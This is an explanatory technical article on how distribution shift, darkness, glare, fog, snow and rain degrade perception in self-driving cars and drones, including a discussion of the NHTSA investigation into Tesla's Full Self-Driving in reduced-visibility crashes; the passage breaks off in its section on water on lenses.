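# Distribution Shift and Rare Operating Conditions as a Cause of Perception Failure in Drones and Self-Driving Vehicles

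## What perception models learn and how conditions depart from it

Self-driving vehicles and autonomous drones steer using a description of their surroundings that software builds from sensor measurements. The sensors and this software together form the perception system, which also estimates the vehicle's own position. Almost all such systems now rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to many recorded and labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The model works well in situations that resemble those examples, but there is no guarantee that it will work in others. A vehicle on public roads or over a disaster area will eventually encounter unfamiliar situations, such as night rain, a street carnival or an object that nobody labelled. A difference between the situations in the training examples and those in operation is called a distribution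 shift. It is one of several causes of failure; a programming error in the braking software, for example, can cause a failure even in ordinary weather.

### From the sensors to the planner

The cars used to record *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore, had six cameras, five radars and one lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Each camera takes twelve pictures a second. The pictures show edges, colours and shading, which are enough to tell a person from a post, but they give distance only indirectly. The lidar turns twenty times a second and returns about 70,000 points per turn, each with a distance accurate to about 2 centimetres. The points carry little information about what they hit, and few of them land on small or distant objects. Radar has the longest range, up to 250 metres on these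 cars compared with 70 for the lidar, and it measures speed directly from the change in frequency of the returning wave. However, it returns even fewer points than lidar and locates objects less precisely.

The camera fires as the lidar's laser sweeps through the middle of the camera's view, so one frame and one scan record the pedestrian at nearly the same instant. A detection network uses these measurements to put a three-dimensional box around each object. Classification gives every box a score for each class on a fixed list (car, pedestrian, bicycle and so on). The highest score determines the label and is also used as the model's confidence, which need not equal its chance of being right. Many networks detect and classify in one pass. A tracker then matches the new boxes with those from earlier frames and calculates each object's speed and heading. Prediction extends each track a few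 seconds ahead, estimating, for example, whether the pedestrian will stay at the kerb or step out. The planner uses these forecasts to choose a path, and low-level controllers turn the path into steering and braking. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the same chain into sense, understand, decide and act, and counts prediction as part of deciding.

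A drone runs a similar chain, usually with lighter sensors and a smaller computer. In both vehicles, errors in one stage affect the later ones. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner won't brake for them unless the tracker retains a box from an earlier frame. If the classifier labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the prediction stage will probably forecast motion at walking speed.

Engineers measure a detector mainly by its detection rate, the share of real objects it finds, and its precision, the share of its reports that correspond to real objects. Accepting less confident reports raises the detection rate and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against detection rate over all confidence thresholds, so a perfect detector scores 100%. The definition of "finding" an object is a convention. Caesar and colleagues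 accept a box if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, and they use four such distances from 0.5 to 4 metres. They ignore the parts of the curve where detection rate or precision is below 10%, and average the results over the distances and over ten classes.

Averages of this kind hide differences between classes. Two of the 2019 baselines, one using only lidar and the other only cameras, had nearly equal averages of 30.5% and 30.4%. But the lidar detector scored 59.7% on pedestrians, against 37.0% for the camera detector, and 1.1% on bicycles, against 24.5%. Bicycles are thin, so few laser pulses come back from them. Newer detectors have long since passed these scores, but the difference between the sensors comes from how they physically work.

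### The training distribution and four ways to leave it

The training distribution p(x, y) describes how often each pairing of a sensor input x and its correct label y occurs in the process that produced the training examples. Two sets of recordings with the same kinds of scene therefore define different distributions if one has a single snowy street in ten thousand recordings and the other has a thousand. Training adjusts the model until its average error over the training examples is low, but this low error is only expected to hold for data drawn from p(x, y).

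One can split the joint distribution in two ways, as p(x) · p(y | x) or as p(y) · p(x | y), and the usual names for shifts say which factor has moved. Hodge and colleagues give the formulas:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. The inputs look different, but each still has the label it would have had before.
- Label shift: p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. Some classes become more or less common, and each looks as it always did.
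- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. The same input now calls for a different answer.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" to mean the appearance of classes that the training labels did not include. The model has no correct label to assign to objects in these classes.

| Shift | Driving | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | A detector trained on daytime streets works at night | A model trained on coastlines from one region and camera flies over another coast with another camera |
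| Label | A new route passes three schools, and children are far more common | A detector trained mostly over car parks searches a beach, where people outnumber cars |
| Concept | A new rule moves people on electric scooters from "pedestrian" to "rider" | A flood survey wants cars standing in water labelled "damaged", formerly just "car" |
| Semantic | A bear stands in a residential street | A paraglider crosses the view of a detector whose labels cover only aircraft and birds |

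The terminology is not settled. Hodge and colleagues classify label and concept shift as "semantic", and use a new class as their example of label shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, treats concept and semantic shift as the same thing. *Ego4OOD* (Vaseqi, 2026) divides shift into covariate, concept and prior shift (another name for label shift). It attributes much concept shift to classes with unclear boundaries, which fits the scooter example. A claim that a method "handles semantic shift" can therefore mean quite different things.

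Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the problem with a search-and-rescue drone. They trained three networks to classify scenes in aerial images, then tested them on two other aerial collections, using only classes that the collections shared. Accuracy was between 97% and 99% on held-out images from the original collection, but fell to between 84% and 93% on the others, with the oldest and smallest network losing the most. The labels meant the same thing throughout, so the inputs had shifted, but Almansour and Tonguz note that their comparison cannot isolate the cause because geography, camera and season all changed together. Many conditions can alter an aerial image, so the drone dataset *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025) records altitude, camera angle, time of day, season and weather. Altitude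 alone changes the size of every object in the image.

Ordinary changes in driving conditions can also cause shifts. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) found measurable differences from one week to the next in road tests of a self-driving vehicle. The differences came from routes with more U-turns, large vehicles cutting in more often, and temporary road changes that slowed the test vehicle.

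### Rare in training, or absent from it

A condition that is scarce in the training data poses a different problem from one that is missing. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, make the difference exact. They treat all data as a mixture of domains, where a domain d might be clear daylight, night rain or a particular city. Each domain has its own distribution P_d, and a weight q_d gives its share of the whole:

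P_train = Σ q_d(train) · P_d  and  P_test = Σ q_d(test) · P_d

If night rain makes up a small share of the training data and a larger share of operating conditions, the change is a subpopulation shift. If the training data contain no night rain, the model must generalise to a new domain. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is less clear when a domain is very rare.

Changing the weights can do harm with no change to the model. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary frames and 20% in night rain, and that 2% of the pedestrians it has to find are in night rain. Its average miss rate is

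0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38%.

In a city where the share is 20%, the same detector misses

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 20% = 4.8%.

That is three and a half times as many, from identical software. Night rain accounted for 29% of the misses in the first city and accounts for 83% in the second. The sum also shows why training neglects the rare condition. In the first city, halving the miss rate in ordinary frames lowers the average by 0.49 points, while halving it in night rain lowers the average by only 0.20. A procedure that minimises average error has more to gain from the ordinary frames. (The weights must count pedestrians and not frames. Night streets are emptier, so the two can differ.)

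Anyone who knows the error rate in each condition can recalculate this sum for a new mix. In the week-to-week road tests, after a similar correction for the changed mix of situations, results from the first period matched those from two later periods to within 1%. This correction is impossible for a condition with zero weight, because there is no error rate to put into the sum.

Detectors can also perform poorly in conditions that are present in their training data. Night made up 11.6% of frames in nuScenes, in both the training and test data, yet average precision at night was 36% lower than on the full validation set for a lidar detector and 55% and 58% lower for two camera detectors. Some of that gap may arise because the night scenes hold few objects and are harder to label. Rain made up 19.4% of frames and had little effect on the three detectors. Average precision fell by 10% for one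 and 6% for another, and rose by 3% for the third. The dataset counts any scene with drops on the windscreen as rain, so these results are weak evidence about heavy rain.

Not every shift causes a failure. Koh and colleagues tested a classifier on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images, where it had to identify which of nine kinds of object appeared in each picture. Under a shift in time of day, accuracy was 89.7%, against 87.1% on familiar data; under a shift in location, it was 86.9%, against 87.9%. Because neither shift lowered accuracy much, they left the dataset out of their benchmark and suggested testing harder tasks, such as locating each object. A planner can use only objects that have been located, and placing a box around a dark coat in a night picture is much harder than noticing that the picture contains a car.

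### Why a model can be confident about something unfamiliar

One might hope that a model would at least report low confidence on strange input. The arithmetic of most classifiers works against this. The network computes a raw score z for each known class, and a function called softmax converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1:

score of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all known classes.

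These numbers must add up to one. If a classifier with three classes, car, pedestrian and cyclist, is shown a bear and produces raw scores of 2, 5 and 1, softmax gives 5% for car, 94% for pedestrian and 2% for cyclist. It cannot assign any probability to "something else". The result also depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so scores of −8, −5 and −9, which mean a poor match with every class, would give the same 94%. That figure shows that the bear resembles a pedestrian more than a car or a cyclist, but not whether it resembles any of them closely.

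Many detectors include a class for background, and a detector can assign an unfamiliar object to that class and report nothing. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) describes a more visible error, in which an overconfident network assigns an unknown object to one of its known classes. Confidence still gives some indication of whether an image is familiar. In one of Almansour and Tonguz's tests, a randomly chosen familiar image had a higher top score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

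### Operational design domain, long tail and corner case

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and hours, in which its maker declares it fit to operate. The ODD does not coincide with the training distribution, as Hodge and colleagues show with the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, so the maker does not claim that the system can read it. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it from only a handful of training images. The model can also fail to learn a sign inside the ODD that has enough training examples, because the training settings that gave the best overall score worked poorly for that sign.

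Even a narrow ODD contains a long tail of situations that are each rare but together occur regularly. If a thousand different rare situations each occur once in 10,000 hours of driving, a car encounters one every ten hours on average. *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out that each further hour of fleet driving yields mostly common scenes, so each new rare one takes more driving to collect. Rare conditions can also occur together. A single roadworks site may have unusual objects (barrels, temporary signs), a lane layout that doesn't match the map, and a worker directing traffic by hand.

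"Corner case" is the popular name for these situations, but its meaning is disputed. Bolte and colleagues found no accepted definition in 2019 and proposed defining a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that the system cannot predict. This excludes an aircraft entering the picture or a distant pedestrian behaving wildly, because both are unpredictable but irrelevant to driving. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) kept that definition and added a catalogue of examples on five levels. It places glare from a low sun or a leaf on the windscreen at the pixel level, heavy snow or left-hand traffic at the domain level, a bear or a person with a walking frame at the object level, a fallen tree or a street demonstration at the scene level, and a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer at the scenario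 level. The catalogue can almost serve as instructions for recording test data, and *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for planners, still sorts corner cases by similar levels.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such lists of corner cases record what people find difficult and ignore what is in the training data. For example, Breitenstein and colleagues list traffic jams as an anomaly, yet the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell for motorways operate only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues call a labelled input a corner case if its probability under the training distribution is close to zero. The corner case is semantic if a new object appears in an otherwise familiar scene, and covariate if the whole input has changed, as in fog. On this definition, whether an input is a corner case depends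 on the model and dataset, and it stops being one once engineers add the condition to the training data.

The objection to the lists is sound, but defining corner cases by their probability has difficulties too. Any single camera image is nearly unique, so its probability cannot be read off a dataset. Estimating it takes a second model, to measure how densely the training examples cover similar images, and a threshold for "close to zero". Low probability is also a poor guide to difficulty. Night driving made up more than a tenth of the nuScenes frames, so it was not a corner case for the detectors, yet it halved the camera detectors' scores. The person behind the trailer may be familiar to the model and still appear too late for the car to stop, which Schmidt and colleagues concede is a matter of behaviour more than of perception. The lists are more useful for deciding what to record and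 stage, but probability is the right quantity for judging whether a given model has any basis for its output.

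## Darkness, glare and sudden changes of light

Darkness and glare are covariate shifts, so more night recordings in the training data should help. However, poor light also removes information from the image before any model processes it, and training cannot restore that information. How much each remedy helps therefore depends on how much information the camera has lost.

### How poor light degrades an image

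A camera pixel collects light for some milliseconds and converts the photons into electrons, which the camera counts as brightness. Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the number varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of √N. This variation is photon noise. Reading out the pixel adds a further error of r electrons, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

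N / √(N + r²).

With read noise of 3 electrons, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons in daylight has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100, while one that collects 25 electrons at night has a ratio of about 4.

Detectors find objects largely through edges, which are differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a pedestrian's coat sends the camera 20% less light than the road behind it. In daylight, neighbouring coat and road pixels differ by 2,000 electrons, about 15 times the noise in that difference. At night they differ by 5 electrons and the noise is about 8, so comparing one pair of pixels gives almost no information about where the coat ends. Averaging over 100 pixels on each side cuts the noise tenfold, which makes the difference about six times the noise. Averaging also blurs the outline, but a large, nearby figure remains detectable, while a distant one covers too few pixels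 to average over.

When headlights are the only light, doubling the distance to a pedestrian cuts both the light reaching each part of the pedestrian and the number of pixels the pedestrian covers to a quarter. The camera therefore collects a sixteenth as many photons from the pedestrian, and the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole figure falls to a quarter or less.

A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs objects at the roadside, because a car at 30 m/s travels a metre in a thirtieth of a second. Raising the gain amplifies the noise along with the signal. Colour deteriorates sooner than brightness because the red, green or blue filter over each pixel blocks much of the light, and the camera calculates colour from the differences between these weaker signals.

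Low sun causes problems by giving the camera too much light. Each pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, and beyond that limit it returns the same maximum value however bright the scene is. The road, the lane markings and the car ahead may all come out white, with no edges between them. The border of the white patch also appears as an edge in the image, although it doesn't match the edge of any object.

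Lens flare also degrades pixels that are not saturated. Some sunlight reflects between the surfaces of the lens or scatters from dirt on the windscreen, adding a veil of light to the picture. If the road yields 100 electrons and the coat 60, their contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 25%. A veil that adds 400 electrons to both reduces it to about 4%. Software can restore the contrast by estimating the veil and subtracting it, but the veil's photon noise remains. Even after subtraction and without any read-out error, the difference between coat and road is only about 1.3 times the noise, compared with about 3 times without the veil.

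Automatic exposure lags behind the sudden change of light at a tunnel mouth because it responds to the brightness of earlier frames, and cameras usually limit each adjustment to prevent flicker. Suppose the tunnel is 100 times darker than the road outside, and the camera takes 30 frames a second and can raise its exposure by 30% per frame. It needs 18 frames, or 0.6 seconds, to adapt. A car at 30 m/s travels 18 metres in that time, and its images are too dark. A similar delay at the exit produces white frames. Even before the car enters, the camera has set its exposure for the daylight around the tunnel mouth, so the inside of the tunnel may appear black and hide a vehicle that has stopped just inside.

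### Detection distance and stopping distance

All these effects shorten the distance at which a detector first finds an object. A car with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a needs a distance of

v·t + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², this gives 30 + 75 = 105 metres. If the detector finds a stationary obstacle only at a shorter distance d, the car still uses up the first 30 metres before it brakes, and it hits the obstacle at

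√(v² − 2a(d − v·t)).

| Obstacle first detected at | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 105 m | 0 |
| 80 m | 17 m/s (62 km/h) |
| 60 m | 23 m/s (84 km/h) |
| 40 m | 28 m/s (101 km/h) |
| 30 m | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |

If the car detects an obstacle at 60 metres, more than half its stopping distance, it still has 60% of its kinetic energy at impact. To stop within 60 metres, it would have to be travelling at no more than about 21.5 m/s (77 km/h). A vehicle that could estimate its detection range could therefore slow down enough to stop within it.

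Driver assistance needs a longer margin, because the driver has to notice a warning and take over. If that takes 2.5 seconds, the car needs 150 metres to stop, so the warning must come 5 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If the driver needs a full second to react, a warning in the last second is useless at any speed.

### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, while a human driver supervises. Just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, according to police (28 November according to the federal regulator), a Tesla Model Y running FSD hit and killed 71-year-old Johna Story on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. KQED reported the state police's account that two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane, and that Story was one of two people who had got out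 of a Toyota 4Runner to help control traffic. The Tesla also hit the 4Runner. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the earlier collision happened in blinding sun glare, and Carscoops describes video from the Tesla in which direct sunlight obscures the road ahead. Tesla later settled a lawsuit by Story's daughter on undisclosed terms.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that occurred after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The evaluation covers about 2.4 million vehicles and is meant to determine whether FSD can "detect and respond appropriately" to such conditions.

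NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026 with a summary under the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The count had risen to nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system, and now alleges more specifically that it fails to detect poor camera visibility and to warn the driver appropriately.

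In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the alert was missing or came too late for the driver to react. In each of these, according to NHTSA, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The supervising driver was therefore the only protection and had no timely warning that anything was wrong.

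Tesla reported the fatal crash to the regulator on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time, which is weaker than claiming it would have prevented them. NHTSA reports this estimate without endorsing it. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

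On the day it closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Electrek (2026), this is the final stage of an investigation, after which NHTSA either drops the matter or seeks a safety recall. In the upgrade notice, NHTSA extends its concern to the degradation detection "both as originally deployed and later updated" and adds six more recent incidents for study. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

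The agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, put 24 numbered requests to Tesla, with a reply due by 12 August. Several cover the quantities needed for the stopping-distance calculation. Tesla must state how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It must also state how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, and how long after that it alerts the driver.

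In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. It has also asked for the degradation detection's rates of correct, false and missed alarms, the number of training examples that showed fog, glare or dust, and what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking. A lower threshold for raising the alarm gives earlier warnings but also more false ones, which drivers may learn to ignore. Nothing published shows where Tesla set the threshold or whether it accepted later warnings to reduce false alarms.

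The investigation provides less evidence about ordinary darkness than about glare. NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes in a footnote that headlights may clear darkness and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate, which would require the distance FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust; a comparison with human drivers would require a similar figure for them. In its letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage broken down by visibility.

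Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, treats the investigation as open. As far as public reports show, by early December NHTSA had announced neither a safety recall nor the end of the investigation, and Tesla had not published its reply. NHTSA's findings of March 2026 therefore remain concerns about a defect that the agency suspects but has not yet confirmed.

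### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the company's choice of sensors by comparing it with human driving. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as saying that "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to do the same. He also said that vision had become so good that radar lowered the combined system's signal-to-noise ratio. DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* reports that he argued in 2025 that lidar and radar can reduce safety because their data may conflict with camera data.

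The analogy shows that driving by sight is possible, but not that sight is enough in every condition. The Arizona crash is a difficult case for it, since human drivers had just collided in the same glare. Drivers can also lower a visor, move their heads or slow down, so matching human vision would take more than a good image. The argument about conflicting sensors is based on a real engineering problem, which is how to combine measurements that disagree. Whether removing a sensor is the safer solution is an empirical question, and Tesla has not published a comparison that would settle it. Tesla gave the regulator, NHTSA, a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to the limitations of a camera-only system and has asked for all related material, but the contents are not public, and the title alone is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

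Tesla's main technical answer to glare is what it calls "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's March 2026 summary, Tesla described this as a breakthrough, including on an April 2025 earnings call, and said that it eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The term probably means that the neural network receives the sensor's raw brightness values instead of a processed image. Ordinary image processing compresses those values into a much smaller range for display and discards faint differences in very dark and very bright areas. A network that works on the raw values could use these differences, so the approach may well help.

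Photon counting cannot eliminate every effect of glare, however. A saturated pixel has the same raw value whatever lies behind the light, and the raw data already contain the photon noise of a flare veil. How much the method helps in practice depends on how often a faint difference survives in the raw data, which only measurements can show. Tesla has not published any, and NHTSA asked in its July letter for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have the feature. The letter also lists photon counting separately from an update called "Vision Failsafe Ranker", so Tesla's estimate about three of the nine crashes, which concerned the degradation detection, should not be read as a test of photon counting.

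In early 2026, Musk posted a reconstructed photon-count image as evidence that Tesla's cameras can see at night and in strong glare, according to DonanımHaber. Such an image shows that some information survives in one scene, which the company chose, but it does not give a detection rate. TTNews reports that Tesla executives also said in April 2026 that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the problem, which suggests that they did not think software alone would solve it for those cars.

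In October 2026, just after Tesla's Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, extended its closing time from 10 to 11 p.m., Musk wrote that the main obstacle to later hours was avoiding pets, "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, notes that the service accepted rides until midnight when it opened in June 2025. A grey kitten on grey asphalt resembles the coat example, but it has almost no contrast with the road and covers few pixels. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, adds that Tesla's manuals reportedly warn of poorer camera performance on dim roads.

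Lambert concludes that lidar is the answer, because it supplies its own light and measures shape instead of contrast. He is right that lidar can work in darkness, but few laser pulses will hit a kitten at a distance because it is so small. DonanımHaber reports that a cat also ended up under a car operated by Waymo, a robotaxi company. Waymo's current cars carry 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. The incident shows that adding sensors doesn't guarantee that a car will avoid an animal. It is little evidence of how well lidar detects cats, because a car can fail to avoid an animal that its sensors have detected.

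### What training data, better sensors and thermal cameras recover

Lidar results can also help estimate how much of the cameras' loss at night comes from poor light. In the nuScenes results, the lidar detector's average precision was 36% lower at night. Darkness hardly affects laser pulses, so this loss probably comes mostly from other features of the night scenes. If those features reduced the two camera detectors' average precision by the same share, the cameras would have kept 64% of it. They actually kept 45% and 42%, so poor light would account for a further loss of about 30% to 34% of that remainder. This estimate is rough because the detectors differ in design and the other features may not have affected them equally. The figures date from 2019, and the relative loss at night may be smaller in current detectors.

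Training on more night recordings can prevent only some failures in the dark. A model can learn that two white lights at equal height are probably a car, or that a pair of moving legs in the headlights has a body above it. Engineers can also create accurately labelled night examples by darkening daytime images and adding artificial noise, as long as the noise resembles that of the real camera. But if a pedestrian's coat differs from the road by less than the noise, even after averaging over the whole figure, an image with the pedestrian can be nearly identical to one without, and no amount of training will enable a model to tell them apart. The nuScenes camera detectors had already trained on plenty of night scenes, and it is uncertain whether a larger share would have closed the gap.

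High-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors address saturation and delayed exposure. Dynamic range is the ratio between the largest signal a pixel can hold and its noise in the dark. A pixel that holds up to 10,000 electrons, with noise in the dark of 3 electrons, has a dynamic range of about 3,300 to 1, or 70 decibels. The brightness of a road with low sun and deep shadow can span a million to one, or 120 decibels. An HDR sensor covers more of this span by combining a long exposure for the shadows with a short one for the bright areas, or by putting a more sensitive and a less sensitive light detector in each pixel. One frame can then show both the inside of a tunnel and the daylight outside, so the car no longer depends on the exposure adapting in time.

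If an HDR camera takes its exposures one after the other, a moving object is in a different place in each and can leave a double outline in the combined image. Many LED traffic lights flicker too quickly for people to notice, and a very short exposure can fall between two flashes, so that a red light appears to be off. HDR also does little to reduce flare, which arises in the lens and windscreen before the light reaches the sensor, and it does not increase the light available in a dark scene.

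A thermal camera works without visible light. It measures the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. Total emission rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a surface at 30 °C emits about 31% more than a similar one at 10 °C. People and animals therefore stand out against a cool road at night, whatever their colour. Low sun also causes far less glare at these wavelengths.

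A thermal camera cannot distinguish a person from the road by temperature when both are equally warm, which can happen on asphalt that has been in the sun all day. Thick clothing hides body heat, and a fallen crate at the temperature of the road may not show up at all. Painted lane markings and the colours of traffic lights are mostly invisible to a thermal camera, so it can only supplement an ordinary one. Ordinary glass blocks the wavelengths it detects, so it has to sit outside the windscreen, exposed to dirt and water. Thermal images look so different from colour images that using them is itself a covariate shift, so a detector needs labelled thermal examples before it can benefit from the extra contrast.

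## Rain, fog, snow and the change of seasons

Fog, rain and snow remove information from an image, as darkness does, but they also add false signals. Fog scatters daylight into the camera, snowflakes reflect laser pulses, and wet roads reflect headlights. Seasons change the objects themselves, so the same street has different edges, colours and outlines in July and January.

### How fog hides an object from a camera

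Fog droplets scatter an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it. The standard model of this process, Koschmieder's law, adds the two effects for each pixel, and *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) applied it to driving images:

I = J·exp(−βd) + A·(1 − exp(−βd))

- I is the brightness that the camera records.
- J is the brightness that the pixel would have in clear air.
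- d is the distance in metres to whatever the pixel shows.
- β is the attenuation coefficient, which gives the strength of the scattering per metre. Thicker fog has a larger β.
- A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it.

The term exp(−βd) is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. Visibility is the distance at which this share falls to 5%, so it equals ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. A visibility of 50 metres means a β of about 0.06 per metre. For an object 30 metres away, exp(−0.06 × 30) is 0.165, so about 17% of its light reaches the camera, and the fog adds 83% of its own full brightness. If a road has a brightness of 100, a pedestrian's coat 60 and the fog 200, the camera records 183 for the road and 177 for the coat, and their contrast falls from 25% to less than 2%.

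*FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses three densities of fog. The model gives these shares of an object's light at different distances:

| Visibility | β per metre | 30 m | 60 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 58% | 34% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 41% | 17% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 17% | 3% | 0.2% |

The model assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that A is constant across the image. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* notes that a constant A is generally realistic only by day. At night, much of the light in the fog comes from the car's own headlights and is brightest just in front of the car.

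### Lidar and radar in fog and snow

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so about exp(−2βd) of its light survives if the fog scatters the laser's infrared light as strongly as visible light. For the object at 30 metres in the thickest fog, that is under 3%. The droplets also reflect light back to the sensor. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, simulate one echo from the solid object and one from the fog, and keep the stronger. When the fog's echo is stronger, the lidar reports a point in the fog instead of on the object behind it. In FogDrive's simulated scans, dense fog produces false points close to the sensor and greatly shortens its range.

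Snowflakes also create false points, block some pulses and weaken others. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, measured these effects in recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where falling snow produced between 0.7% and 28% of the points in a scan. They ran five lidar detectors, trained only on clear-weather data, on 4,100 frames with 30,104 labelled cars. Average precision rose for all five as the snow became heavier. It also tended to rise with heavier snow in a Canadian dataset recorded with a different lidar, after the detectors had been trained on part of that dataset.

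Yang and Bos filtered out the lidar points caused by falling snow to test whether the snow itself was improving detection. In the Michigan data, filtering improved average precision by 6.72% on average, so the snow points had been reducing precision, but scores still rose with heavier snow. In the Canadian data, filtering made almost no difference. The number of lidar points on a car and its distance best predicted whether a detector found it, while snowfall intensity had almost no predictive value.

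Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on the cars increased the number of lidar points. It enlarges the surface and scatters laser light in all directions, whereas bare paint and glass reflect much of it away like a mirror. This is a hypothesis, and the scenes with heavy snow may have differed in other ways. They also labelled only cars, so the result may not hold for pedestrians, who rarely stay still long enough for snow to build up on them. Even so, a detector's score in "heavy snow" may not measure the effect of falling snow alone. An earlier evaluation found that heavy snow cut vehicle detection by up to 50%, but Yang and Bos point out that it pooled recordings from different lidars, which could account for part of the loss.

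Fog affects radar much less than it affects cameras and lidar. Car radars use waves about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets have radii of up to 15 micrometres, according to *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025). Waves so much longer than the droplets pass through fog with little loss. FogDrive therefore adds fog to its camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data unchanged, because adding fog to it would simulate a failure that does not occur in reality.

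Raindrops are millimetres across, much closer to the radar's wavelength, so heavy rain does weaken the signal and add false echoes. Wet snow or ice on the sensor's cover can block it. Even in good weather, radar measures direction imprecisely. Its angular resolution is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so at a distance of 100 metres, an antenna 10 centimetres wide can only separate objects that are at least about 4 metres apart. That is wider than a lane, so the radar may detect a stopped car without showing which lane it is in. Stopped cars also return echoes similar to those from bridges and manhole covers, and some driver-assistance systems ignore stationary echoes to avoid braking unnecessarily. People reflect radar far more weakly than cars do, and radar cannot read lane markings or traffic lights.

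### Water on lenses and roads

Raindrops in the air obscure the view less than fog, because the same amount of water scatters less light when it forms a few large drops than when it forms many tiny ones. Much of the harm comes from water that has landed. A drop on the lens bends light from another part of the scene into the pixels behind it, and it is too close to be in focus, so part of the picture becomes a blur. The drop can stay there for many frames, which makes it harder for the tracker to bridge the gap. Wipers clear the windscreen, but many side and rear cameras have none, and neither do most cameras on drones. (Delivery drones have also fallen in rain, after errors in their measured height.)

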